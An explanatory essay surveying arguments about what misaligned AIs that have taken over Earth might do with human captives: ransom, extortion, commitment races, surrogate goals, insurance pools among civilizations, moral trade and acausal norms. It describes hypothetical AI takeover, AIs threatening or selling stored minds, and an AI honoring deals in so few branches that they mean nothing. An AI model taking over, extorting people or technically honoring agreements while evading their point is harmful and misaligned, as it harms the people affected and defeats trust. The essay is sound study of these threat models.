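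Greenblatt uses a narrower definition of death in his notes for Redwood Research. He counts an upload made without consent as death only if the person would reject it on reflection. They might reject it because of what happens to them afterward, so whether somebody survived the takeover could depend on who buys their scan a billion years later.

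## Ransom and threats against those who care about humans

When aligned civilizations are willing to give up resources to protect humans, others gain a reason to threaten humans. An extortionist harms people, or threatens to, only so that these civilizations will give it resources to stop, whereas a sadist wants people to suffer whether or not anyone else cares. The extortionist might be the AI that holds the humans, or a distant party that offers the AI planets for mistreating them. Most hostile buyers have little reason to want the people of the conquered Earth, since they could make humans of their own. An extortionist wants those people in particular, because survivors in other branches would give the most to protect them.

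### What makes an offer a threat

A party makes a threat when it commits to doing something against its own interests, only because that would be bad for the target, in order to change what the target does. Asking what the party would do if nobody cared about humans helps distinguish a threat from an ordinary offer.

| What happens if humanity's friends don't pay | Would it happen if nobody cared about humans? | What it is |
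|---|---|---|
| The AI sells Earth to a staple-maker | Yes | A competing purchase |
| The AI asks ten times its reservation price, then turns Earth into paperclips | Yes | A high asking price |
| The AI runs stored minds in misery | No | A threat |

Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose the AI would accept one planet for Earth, humanity's friends offer three, and the AI holds out for five. If it then destroys Earth, it has only done what it would have done without any buyers. But it turned down a profit of two planets to try to get more from the friends, which looks a lot like a threat.

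### Why refusing can beat paying

Suppose rescuers would give as many as 20 planets to prevent some harm to the captives. An extortionist demands 5 planets, and carrying out the harm would leave it 1 planet worse off. The table lists the extortionist's gain first and the rescuers' second.

| | Rescuers pay | Rescuers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist makes the threat | +5, −5 | −1, −20 |
| Extortionist makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

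Once the extortionist has made the threat, paying looks better, since the rescuers would lose 5 planets instead of suffering a harm worth 20. But an extortionist that can predict the rescuers' policy will consider it before deciding whether to threaten them. If they would pay, it gains 5, so it makes the threat. If they would refuse, it would lose 1, so it leaves the captives alone. Rescuers who refuse therefore lose nothing, while those who pay lose 5, and probably more, because an extortionist that knows they will pay can ask for almost 20.

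Logical decision theory therefore recommends refusing. Soares argued for this in 2022, in the case where humans threaten an AI. An imaginary opponent in his post suggested that surviving humans could run many copies of the AI and give no reward to any copy that had betrayed them. Soares replied that this is a threat in the technical sense, since the humans would give up resources to make the AI worse off in order to change its behavior. Giving in would invite more threats, but if the AI doesn't give in, nobody gains by making the copies, so it very likely exists only once and gets its full reward.

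The same reasoning should protect those who care about humans, but only if they refuse threats very reliably. With the payoffs above, a threat is profitable if the chance that they give in is more than one in six. If the extortionist gives up only a thousandth of a planet to carry out the harm, a chance of about one in 5,000 is enough. Harming stored minds could easily take that little, because running them uses so little power.

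A single threat also reaches everyone who cares about the captives, so it could be worthwhile for an extortionist even if only a few people pay. Unless other civilizations can restrain the extortionist, it could rely on the same small faction that Matolcsi expects to pay for rescues.

### Threateners who go ahead anyway

Some extortionists might make threats regardless of what they expect the rescuers to do. Let *f* be the share of possible extortionists who do this, and suppose the others only threaten people who will pay. Rescuers who always pay lose 5 planets per possible extortionist, since all of them make threats. Rescuers who always refuse lose 20*f* planets per possible extortionist on average. Refusing is therefore better if *f* is less than 25%, or less than 95% if extortionists demand 19 planets instead of 5.

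Soares thinks an AI should refuse even people who really would carry out their threats. If they would do the harm however the AI responds, giving in gains it nothing. If they would do it only to an AI that refuses, giving in rewards everyone who can imitate them. Other parties would "lobotomize themselves" to remove their ability to back down, and hide the evidence, if that let them take the AI's resources. They would then look the same as agents that never had that ability. Soares adds that people who defend a threat by saying it might work have already lost, since they are admitting they would drop it if they knew it wouldn't.

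Under logical decision theory, a rule against paying extortionists follows only if enough potential extortionists respond to incentives. Soares acknowledged that this condition is a guess about what other agents are like. He allowed that an agent following the theory could give in to a stubborn extortionist if nobody it might ever meet would be tempted to fake the same stubbornness. He made a similar point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where such an agent defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it but would cooperate if most of its other opponents punished agents that take advantage of rocks.

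### Disputes over what counts as a threat

A policy of refusing threats is unclear wherever the line between threats and offers is unclear. One commenter on Soares's argument pointed out that an AI about to take over is implicitly threatening humans too, so it may not be entitled to dismiss humans' demands as threats.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi wrote that every simulated AI should be better off for having been created, even one that destroys its Earth. He wanted this partly for moral reasons and partly so that AIs wouldn't classify the deal as a threat. But under his plan, an AI that only wants to survive would have at most a 25% chance of surviving if it harms the humans. That is a gain compared with never having existed, but a punishment compared with a simulation that simply carries on. An AI that refuses all threats would have to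 decide which comparison to use when judging the deal.

Two parties who both refuse to give in to bullying can end up in a disaster if they disagree about what counts as bullying. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, described this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He called agents that care only about the consequences of their actions both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to any credible threat because they don't care how it came about.

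Such agents have a reason to commit before others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses, so the first driver to throw out their steering wheel wins. If both do so at once, they crash. For agents that predict each other, being first depends little on clock time. An agent must adapt to whatever commitments it knows about when it chooses, so it is tempted to commit early in its own reasoning, before it has learned much about the others.

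Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that each think about bullying for a while and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One thinks it is bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution, the split that gives the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. For example, suppose the first AI can gain anything up to 10, and the second gains 10 minus 0.4 for every unit the first takes. The Nash solution gives them 10 and 6, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 7.1 each. The first AI therefore asks for 10 and the second for 7.1. Each asks only for what it considers fair but looks like a bully to the other, so when they meet many years later, they are locked into a war.

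An aligned civilization and the AI that holds Earth could get stuck in the same way over what the civilization should give in exchange for the humans. Kokotajlo worried that an aligned AI might get into fights with agents across the multiverse that hold other values, and that people would then wish they had built a paperclip-maker. An AI that shares human values cares about beings who can suffer, so its opponents could threaten to hurt them, whereas threats against a paperclip-maker's paperclips would not hurt anyone.

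One objection is that an AI would be too clever to make such a reckless commitment. Kokotajlo answered that an AI is under pressure to commit before thinking things through, so it might do so while it is still less wise than the people who foresee the problem. Another objection is that threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among humans. He replied that an AI can bind itself just by altering its code, and may be harder to retaliate against.

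*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent could resist influence from distant parties by not simulating them until it had made its own commitments. Within days, its author announced a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent s-risks, said that AIs that can make credible commitments could agree to cooperate only with others who have made the same commitment, but they could also lock in demands that can't all be met.

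### Turning threats toward something harmless

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Tobias Baumann suggests a way to make threats less harmful if they are carried out. An agent could give itself an extra goal that nobody has any other reason to care about, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. If Alice comes to care about this more than about her own life, Bob should threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses his demand and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and nobody gets hurt.

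Alice may still hand over her money after adopting a surrogate goal, because she should respond to threats about spheres just as she used to respond to threats against her life. If the new goal made her harder to extort, Bob might punish her for adopting it by attacking what she originally cared about. If making spheres were easier than committing murder, she would attract more threats. Baumann therefore wants the new goal to be exactly as attractive a target as the old one, which is hard because the price of platinum can change. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), he adds that each side may not know exactly how attractive the other finds each threat.

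Bob must also believe that Alice really has the new goal. But once she has it, she has a reason to hide it, since anyone who finds out can use it against her. Baumann thinks this may be less of a problem for advanced AIs, because a threatener could check by running a faithful simulation of its target. Yudkowsky, who proposed a similar idea independently, thought the fix wouldn't last, because once Alice cares about spheres, she has the same reason to protect them with another surrogate goal. Baumann replied that Alice could commit to making no further changes, and that an agent that chooses whole policies in advance wouldn't need to change its goals at all. It could act as if it cared about spheres whenever somebody threatened it with one.

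Stored humans raise a further difficulty because many civilizations may care about them. Baumann argues that if Alice's relatives also don't want her to die, and each of them picks a different surrogate goal, Bob may go back to threatening Alice's life, since that one threat affects the whole family. Rescuers in different branches would also need to choose the same surrogate goal without communicating. Some might prefer a less common goal that attracts fewer threats, and leave the others to deal with the extortionists.

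Caspar Oesterheld first proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In 2022, he and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer published a more general version, the safe Pareto improvement. This is a change in how the parties play that leaves each at least as well off as they would have been without it, whatever the original outcome would have been. The parties don't have to predict that outcome or agree on which outcome is fair.

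In the earlier example, if the rescuers would have given in, they still hand over 5 planets. If they would have refused, the extortionist uses its one planet to make spheres, and the rescuers lose nothing instead of 20. The extortionist never does worse than before, so it has no reason to object. The argument requires both sides to behave as they would have in the old game. If the rescuers refuse more often because they know that only spheres are at stake, the extortionist will go back to threatening humans.

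*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a method called renegotiation. Each party's program works out what would have happened by default, and if that outcome is wasteful, the programs replace it with one that is better for both parties. Using this method to spare the extortionist the loss of its one planet as well would be a mistake, because the extortionist would then lose nothing when a threat was refused and could threaten everybody in case somebody gave in.

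These methods depend on credible commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that can be verified afterward. That could work for aliens at the border of the AI's territory, who might inspect what it has done. Rescuers in another branch will never see what happened to the captives, so they have to rely on prediction.

### When ransom frees captives

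Ransom needs separate treatment from threats because paying may free the captives. If an AI scans people while it takes Earth apart for its matter, and then offers to sell the scans, it isn't threatening anyone, because the people would have died even if nobody had wanted to buy the scans. However, paying might give sellers a reason to take more captives.

Economists have studied this question because charities bought enslaved people in Sudan to free them. Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger analyzed the practice with a supply-and-demand model in *Some Simple Analytics of Slave Redemption* (2007). Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's economics textbook, published by Macmillan, gives a numerical example in which owners buy 1,000 slaves a year at $15 each before the charities arrive. If raiders can't capture any more people, the charities drive the price up to $50, so owners buy only 200 and the other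 800 go free. If higher prices lead raiders to capture more people, the price rises only to $30, and raiders capture 2,200. The charities free 1,600 of them, but 1,200 people would never have been captured without the charities' money.

The textbook also considers a police program that buys back guns in one city. The police buy 5,000 guns, but so many cheap guns are available elsewhere that neither the price nor the number of guns on the street changes.

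| Supply | Sold in total | Bought by charities or police | Left with other buyers | Change in the number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (slaves) | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | −800 |
| Rises with the price (slaves) | 2,200 | 1,600 | 600 | −400 |
| Unlimited at the same price (guns) | 6,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

An AI that has taken over Earth and cannot copy its captives is in the first row. There are about eight billion people and it can't capture more, so each one the rescuers buy is one fewer in captivity. The payments are also unlikely to cause more takeovers. If a ransom were worth a ten-millionth of everything the AI could reach, it would make a takeover only a ten-millionth more rewarding. The main exception is a slightly kind AI that would have let the humans live freely but now has a reason to hold them for payment.

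An AI that can copy its captives can sell a scan of a person and still keep one, so the purchase lets one more person live well but frees nobody from the AI. The rescuers would have to buy a promise about every copy, including those the AI hasn't made yet. A distant buyer that can predict all of the AI's future conduct might be able to secure such a promise. An ordinary buyer at the border would have to inspect the AI's territory or trust the AI.

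If the AI can also create new people, it can make them miserable solely to get rescuers to pay to end the misery. This is also a threat, so the case for refusing applies. Rescuers could try to help existing people without rewarding this threat by paying only for people who were alive at the takeover, and only once for each person, so that an AI would earn nothing by making more. But the rescuers most willing to help strangers would probably also care about the new people, and would find this rule the hardest to keep.

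Rogers and Swinnerton (2004), in *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves*, look at markets where sellers need time to find buyers. Charities that buy slaves' freedom shorten the wait, which makes capturing people more profitable even if the price never changes, so a steady price doesn't show that the charities are harmless. They also find that charities that pay only the average market price can't free slaves who are already working for an owner, because the owner won't sell for less than the slave's work is worth. Similarly, rescuers who offer the price of an idle brain scan would fail to free the people in a researcher's experiments, who need rescuing most.

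### Whether to promise payment now

Matolcsi wanted people to commit publicly to his plan, and said in his post that he was willing to put a lot of his own resources into it if he lived to see the future he described. He invited readers to find holes in the plan and promised to say within two weeks whether he still stood by it.

The most popular reply in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* came from Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research. He advised people not to commit to the plan, but only to thinking carefully about the argument after superintelligence arrives and carrying out the plan if it still seems good. He wrote that acausal trade is "potentially really scary" and saw no need for strong commitments. Greenblatt also thought a commitment was unnecessary except under fairly narrow assumptions. It might matter for the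 timing problem he raised elsewhere, of influencing an AI during its takeover.

Dai doubted that any promise made now could bind future people, and thought that Matolcsi's argument loses much of its force without a commitment, since nobody knows whether those people will want to give the AI planets. Another commenter replied that a young AI won't know either, but would put the chance at about a half and still take the deal. A half chance of ten planets is worth five on average, which is more than the one the AI gives up.

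Matolcsi said he wanted to commit because he expected his values to change. He is now afraid that AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a few planets to prevent it seems obviously worthwhile. A million years after a happy outcome, he might have become a total utilitarian who sees no point in the trade. He described the commitment as his present self yelling at his future self to bail people out anyway. Dai compared this to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, and asked why the adult would listen. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, said he had known a few adults who made such commitments to themselves, though he wouldn't believe most people who said they would follow through.

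Matolcsi conceded to Shlegeris that acausal trade can be scary if nobody works out how to handle blackmail, and that he shouldn't make a blanket commitment. He still wanted to promise more than careful thought, because he was afraid of what his comfortable future self would conclude. He proposed promising to carry out the plan if it turns out to have no serious additional downsides and its costs and benefits are roughly what they seemed in 2024. This would let him back out if extortion proved to be a real problem, but not just because he had stopped being afraid.

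His list of rewards is also harder for extortionists to exploit than a general promise to help would be. An AI can learn from it that some humans will reward it, and roughly how much. But because the reward shrinks when people are harmed, an AI can't get a larger one by treating them worse. A promise to offer whatever it takes to end human suffering would give an AI a reason to cause more of it.

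## Whether friendly buyers would outbid or exclude hostile ones

An AI that can copy its captives could take payment from both friendly and hostile buyers for the same people. Friendly buyers can respond by paying the AI more to turn hostile buyers away than those buyers would pay for access, or by giving hostile buyers a reason not to bid. The first option depends on how much friendly buyers own and how much of it they would spend.

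### The insurance pool

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources. He expected it to care a lot about not being exterminated, and often to spend a moderate amount rescuing other species or unlucky versions of itself. Even if its share were only a thousandth, he thought stopping an AI from killing as many people as possible would take fairly few resources. With that share, evolved life could compensate each misaligned AI for about half a year's delay by spending a ten-millionth of its resources on rescues, assuming no aliens were racing the AI for territory.

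Greenblatt's case for an insurance pool starts from civilizations that seem about as competent as humanity and don't yet know whether they will survive. He took Soares's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover to be about 85%. Even so, he thought it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of these civilizations would fail, and a surviving 0.1% could easily bail out the rest. He put the chance of a takeover on Earth at 35% himself, and guessed that 30% of similar civilizations would survive even if the problem turned out to be unusually hard.

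Soares replied that failures may be much more correlated than this. If a far wiser species could solve alignment and humanity is nowhere near able to, then civilizations like humanity's will nearly all fail together. Pooling with them would be little better than pooling with every branch of human history since 12,000 years ago. The wiser species would have no reason to join, which Soares compared to people not sharing cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumor.

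Greenblatt answered that the smoker could have joined at the age of ten. Suppose the inhabitants of every planet now estimate their chance of a takeover at 50%, but could learn by thinking harder that the true figure is either almost 0% or almost 100%. They would all want to sign before finding out.

To Soares, this seems like a deal that would fail once anyone examined it closely. He accepts that an agent can sensibly agree to ignore some facts, such as a distant digit of pi, if it gets something in return for choosing as though it didn't know them. But a civilization's competence is closely tied to its ability to reason at all. A competent one would lose a lot by ignoring what it could work out, and would suspect the others of trying to cheat it. He also expects it to find better uses for the resources it sets aside for insurance, such as protecting the branches where its own rogues launched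 an AI too early.

JamesFaville, a commenter who has worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thought Soares was considering the wrong party. Present-day humans can't make their choices depend on what aliens do, but the aligned AI they would build if they succeeded could. Its ability to reason has little to do with how competent its makers were, so it can treat their competence like the digit of pi. Insurers would take account of a civilization's physical history, but not of the logical facts that determine whether such a history ends in an aligned AI. Humanity would then enter the pool as a party with perhaps a 15% chance of success, even if it turned out to survive in only a tiny fraction of branches.

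This would also address much of the correlation between similar civilizations' failures, which comes mostly from logical facts they share, such as how hard alignment is. But it works only if powerful agents ignore facts they could easily discover, and Soares acknowledged that nobody has a full theory of when they should.

### Making failures less alike

A LessWrong post from May 2025 suggested that civilizations could deliberately break the correlation. Each planet would draw a random number on an agreed date, and if it landed in the top 5%, people there would do whatever Soares and Yudkowsky advised, with less argument and more urgency. Turchin and Yampolskiy's *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox* had earlier proposed random strategies for a related problem, the possibility that nobody has seen aliens because every civilization runs into the same unforeseen disaster,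 even while trying to avoid it. The paper is named after a story in which a man flees Death and goes to the city where Death expects him. Choosing his destination at random would make him harder to predict.

For example, suppose there are two strategies for surviving AI. One works everywhere and the other nowhere, but nobody knows which. If every civilization picks the same one, there is a 50% chance that nobody is left to pay for rescues. If 5% pick the other, at least 5% survive either way. By spending a ten-millionth of their resources, the survivors could pay each fallen civilization's AI for about 25 years' delay, again assuming no aliens are nearby.

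Randomizing loses nothing if the two strategies look equally good. If one looks worse, the civilizations that try it lower the average chance of survival, and the post conceded that a total utilitarian might object. Someone who mainly wants a few rescuers to exist would accept the loss. The plan also needs civilizations to follow the result of the draw, which would be hard when most of their people think the chosen strategy is wrong.

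### Whether the payouts would be noticed

Soares did not deny that an insurance pool might pay something, but he thought the payments would be basically negligible next to sales to nearby aliens and whatever a coalition of distant parties bought for humanity out of kindness.

He added that an AI might toss quantum coins and honor the insurance by giving humans a future in so few of its branches that it made no practical difference to what they should expect. An AI that received very little in return would have good reason to do this if the buyers accepted it.

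JamesFaville gave the most explicit odds. They are rough guesses, and they apply only if humanity fails at alignment and doesn't survive to a substantial extent in some cheaper way:

| How humanity might survive a misaligned AI | Guess |
|---|---|
| Some sort of insurance trade | 30% |
| Something like evidential cooperation, in which distant parties help each other because their choices are correlated | 15% |
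| Schemes that look similar but differ more substantially | 10% |

The commenter didn't say whether these outcomes exclude one another, so the guesses can't simply be added up to 55%.

JamesFaville also doubted that the friendly offer competes much with others, because an AI that profits from sparing humans can spend the profit on its other deals. It would refuse only in special cases, for instance if another party demanded all its resources at once, if finding its trading partners took too much effort, or if humanity's successors put too many restrictions on how it could use its payment. This list omits buyers who want the captives to suffer. Their offers do compete with the friendly one, so 30% is probably too high for the chance that friendly buyers win when hostile ones are bidding. In any case, JamesFaville cares more about reducing the branch weight of people in terrible situations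 than about survival or raising the share of people in good ones.

### A small, determined minority

Friendly buyers could own almost everything and still lose to hostile buyers who care more. As an illustration, if friendly buyers owned half of all resources and spent one part in 100 million of their share on captives in fallen worlds, hostile buyers who owned only 0.1% of all resources but spent a tenth of their share on those captives would outspend them 20,000 to one.

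| Share of their wealth that kind parties spend | Kind bid, as a share of all resources | Hostile bid | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part in 100 million | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ | Hostile parties, by a factor of 20,000 |
| 0.02% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | Neither |
| 0.1% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | Kind parties, by a factor of 5 |

The bid in the first row would be generous if there were no rivals. It could cover about 50 years' delay for each of the AIs that hold the other half of all resources, if they have no aliens to race. It still loses, because friendly buyers who want to shut out a hostile one have to beat the hostile bid as well as the AI's reservation price.

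Matolcsi calculated that if the universe were divided equally among everyone now alive, 80 people could secure a year's delay by giving up their entire shares. On the kind side, 1.6 million of every eight billion people would have to do so to match the hostile bid in the table, and eight million would have to do so to bid five times as much. In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt acknowledged that nearly everyone elsewhere might have better uses for their resources than rescuing humans. He thought a tiny fraction of them could still be enough if they spent a non-trivial share of what they had. However, a tiny fraction of hostile parties could also be enough.

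A commenter on those notes explained why caring about something a little doesn't usually mean spending a little on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just eats peaches and doesn't devote 1% of their pantry to apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of caring that does lead to spending, and that he thought even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

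The peach example is more of a problem for hostile buyers. A sadist would spend nothing on captives, because it could get more suffering for its money by making its own people. A party would need to care about these particular people more than about almost anything else it could do with the money to spend a tenth of its wealth on them. Somebody obsessed with punishing them might care that much, and so might the aliens with rituals that Greenblatt mentioned. An extortionist might also spend that much if it expected to be paid.

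Kind parties could plausibly give 0.1%. Rich countries give about 0.3% of their national income as foreign aid, though not purely out of kindness. Matolcsi guessed that people would readily give up to a ten-millionth to save others from death, and they should be willing to give more to prevent something worse. But the people on the winning side will have been safe for a very long time, and they cannot see the hostile bid. They would have to give thousands of times more than the AI requires because of an enemy they only suspect exists.

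Hostile buyers can also concentrate their bids. Suppose they spend only a millionth of their 0.1%, which is a fifth of the smallest bid from kind parties in the table. If the kind parties spread their payments evenly over all fallen worlds, the hostile buyers could match them in a fifth of those worlds. If they bid on only one world in 10,000, they could outbid the kind parties there by a factor of 2,000. An AI could arrange this within a single history by tossing quantum coins to decide who gets the captives in which branches. A friendly majority can therefore limit hostile buyers to a small share of branches much more easily than it can shut them out.

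### Paying hostile buyers to abstain

Kind parties might do better by trading with the hostile buyers directly. In 2015, Toby Ord described this kind of bargain as moral trade, an exchange made possible by differences in people's moral views. In a typical case, one person thinks factory farming is terrible and another cares mainly about global poverty. If the first gives money to the poor and the second stops eating meat, both think the world has become better.

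Such a trade could be much cheaper than an auction. Suppose the hostile parties would pay 10⁻⁴ of all resources for the captives but value having them at 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. They would gain only 2 × 10⁻⁵ from the purchase, so the kind parties could offer them slightly more than that to stay away. The kind parties would also have to pay the AI its reservation price, which is tiny by comparison. Outbidding the hostile parties would take about five times as much.

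The agreement would forbid only what the hostile party gave up, and the hostile party would comply because it ended up better off by its own standards. This would work best with buyers who don't care about suffering as such. The May 2025 post on random strategies noted that misaligned AIs might run painful simulations of history for information, and that halving the suffering would make the simulations only slightly less accurate. Survivors could get that change by offering very little in return. A sadist would want more, but might accept planets full of something else it liked. Some punishers might refuse any offer, because they would see it as a bribe to let the guilty go.

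Ord pointed out that moral traders must each trust that the other will do what it promised and would not have done it anyway. The second kind of trust is harder to establish here, because once kind parties are known to compensate others for not hurting people, others can gain by seeming or becoming hostile. Compensation to a punisher could become ransom even if neither side changed its behavior.

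Parties that predict each other well enough to trade acausally can probably tell a real cruel wish from a pretended one. But a party that deliberately gave itself such a wish would really have it. The kind parties would have to consider how each party came to have its wish, and reward only those that would have been cruel even if nobody had ever rewarded restraint. Matolcsi's rule for rewarding AIs has the same aim, since it gives an AI nothing extra for having had worse plans at the start.

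### Compromise through correlated choices

Perhaps the hostile party would hold back even if no one offered it anything. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma between two very similar players. If they are likely to make the same choice, one player's cooperation is evidence that the other cooperates too. In a very large universe, many agents elsewhere must be reasoning about the same question in a similar way. An agent that takes their values into account therefore has evidence that they take its values into account too. Researchers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

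Unlike the trades described so far, it doesn't require predicting any particular partner or exchanging favors. A weak correlation with each distant agent could also be enough. A choice that makes a difference to one in a thousand of a million independent agents still affects about a thousand of them.

Oesterheld concluded that cooperators should all maximize the same weighted sum of everybody's preferences, with impartial weights. He inferred that people should promote moral pluralism and moral reflection, and make sure their wiser descendants cooperate in this way. The weighted sum doesn't rule anything out completely. A minority's wishes count according to its weight, and a cruel wish counts too if its holder is a cooperator.

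With the shares used above, hostile parties have 0.1% of the weight and kind ones 50%, so the compromise would let the hostile parties harm captives only if they cared more than 500 times as strongly as the kind parties did. The auction has the same threshold, since the two sides tied when the hostile parties spent 10% of their wealth and the kind ones spent 0.02%. Under the compromise, however, cooperators count each other's wishes even when nobody has made an offer. An AI that followed it might spare humans because distant parties would want it to, without receiving any payment.

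Comparing how strongly humans and aliens care about something requires a common scale, and there is no obvious one. One option is to rescale each party's preferences so that they all vary by the same amount across possible outcomes. This stops anyone from gaining influence by claiming to have extremely strong preferences. However, a party with a single obsession would have all its influence on that one subject, while a kind civilization's would be spread over thousands of concerns, so a 500-fold difference in their influence on that subject is easier to reach than it sounds.

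A hostile party would cooperate only if it thought its choice was correlated with the choices of others who could help it. This correlation matters most to agents whose goals extend across the universe. A punisher who cared only about the captives it already held would gain nothing from distant cooperators, and an agent that followed causal decision theory would ignore them. One commenter on the EA Forum suggested that more powerful beings have less to gain from cooperating, though even a powerful being can't be sure how it ranks against others.

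Defenders of the idea accept that agents in different situations have different options, and that it may be unclear which of those options count as cooperating. An FAQ by some supporters mentions unpublished arguments that this problem makes the whole idea irrelevant. The supporters disagree because they think very different agents could still make the same general commitment to benefit everyone who cooperates. In 2023, Johannes Treutlein modeled the problem as bargaining between parties who are uncertain about each other's values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists research on the subject from 2017 to 2025, but says the subject is not currently a priority for the organization.

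### Norms against trading in people

Andrew Critch thinks people pay too much attention to trades between two parties. In 2023, he argued that civilizations reasoning about one another would form something more like a society, whose members could agree on norms and refuse to deal with those who broke them. He called this acausal normalcy because he expected the norms to look quite ordinary.

He supported this with Payor's lemma, a result in logic. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in some group respects a norm. Suppose we can prove the following: if there is a proof that *x* is true whenever *x* is provable, then *x* is true. By the lemma, whose proof takes six lines, *x* is then true. Members whose policies meet this condition will therefore all respect the norm, without simulating one another or reasoning endlessly about one another's guesses.

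The lemma applies to any norm, including a cruel one, so the norm's content has to come from elsewhere. Critch suggests respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a family's home or a country's border. One party should get another's consent before crossing them. He thinks aliens should get humanity's consent before visiting Earth, and distant civilizations should get it before filling Earth's surroundings with copies of themselves.

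A norm like this would forbid most of the purchases hostile buyers want, because the captives haven't agreed to them. It would also forbid some purchases by well-meaning buyers, such as aliens who want to remove people's ability to feel pain. A hostile party might comply if it had other wishes that it could satisfy only by trading with the rest of the society, and if avoiding the embargo mattered more to it than owning the captives. The embargo would therefore restrain researchers and collectors better than anyone with a single obsession.

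Critch warned that norms can be broken, and that humans often treat each other badly despite sharing many of them. He strongly suspected that AIs would not automatically discover and obey the acausal norms, and he did not think those norms could be relied on to prevent atrocities or human extinction. A more skeptical commenter on LessWrong argued that people's boundaries hold in practice because anyone who crosses them can expect a damaging fight, and that humans could not put up such a fight against an AI that had replaced them at every job. If the commenter is right, the captives' boundaries would be safe only as long as somebody powerful cared whether they were crossed.

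A shared norm might help most against extortion. JamesFaville doubts that targets can prevent threats just by each refusing to give in, because threateners have a matching incentive to go ahead whatever their targets do. Cooperation among targets could make a world without threats more likely, although the commenter thinks other factors could make it less likely. A civilization that gives in makes it more attractive to threaten the others, so they have a reason to hold it to the norm.

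In 2024, Nick Bostrom named the possible enforcer of such norms the "cosmic host", meaning the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. Its members might be advanced alien civilizations, superintelligent AIs, simulators, or powerful parties in other branches. Bostrom argued that such a host may well exist, and that humans have moral and practical reasons to build AIs that are good citizens by its standards. He recommended humility over an insistence that human norms always win.

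A hostile buyer that was weaker than the host would have a practical reason to obey its norms, even if it had no interest in trade. But nobody knows what those norms are, and the host could be powerful without being kind. If most of its members were misaligned AIs, they might agree on rules that protected their own territory and goals but let each AI do what it liked with the species that built it. Under such rules, an AI that had taken over Earth could sell its captives to the highest bidder.
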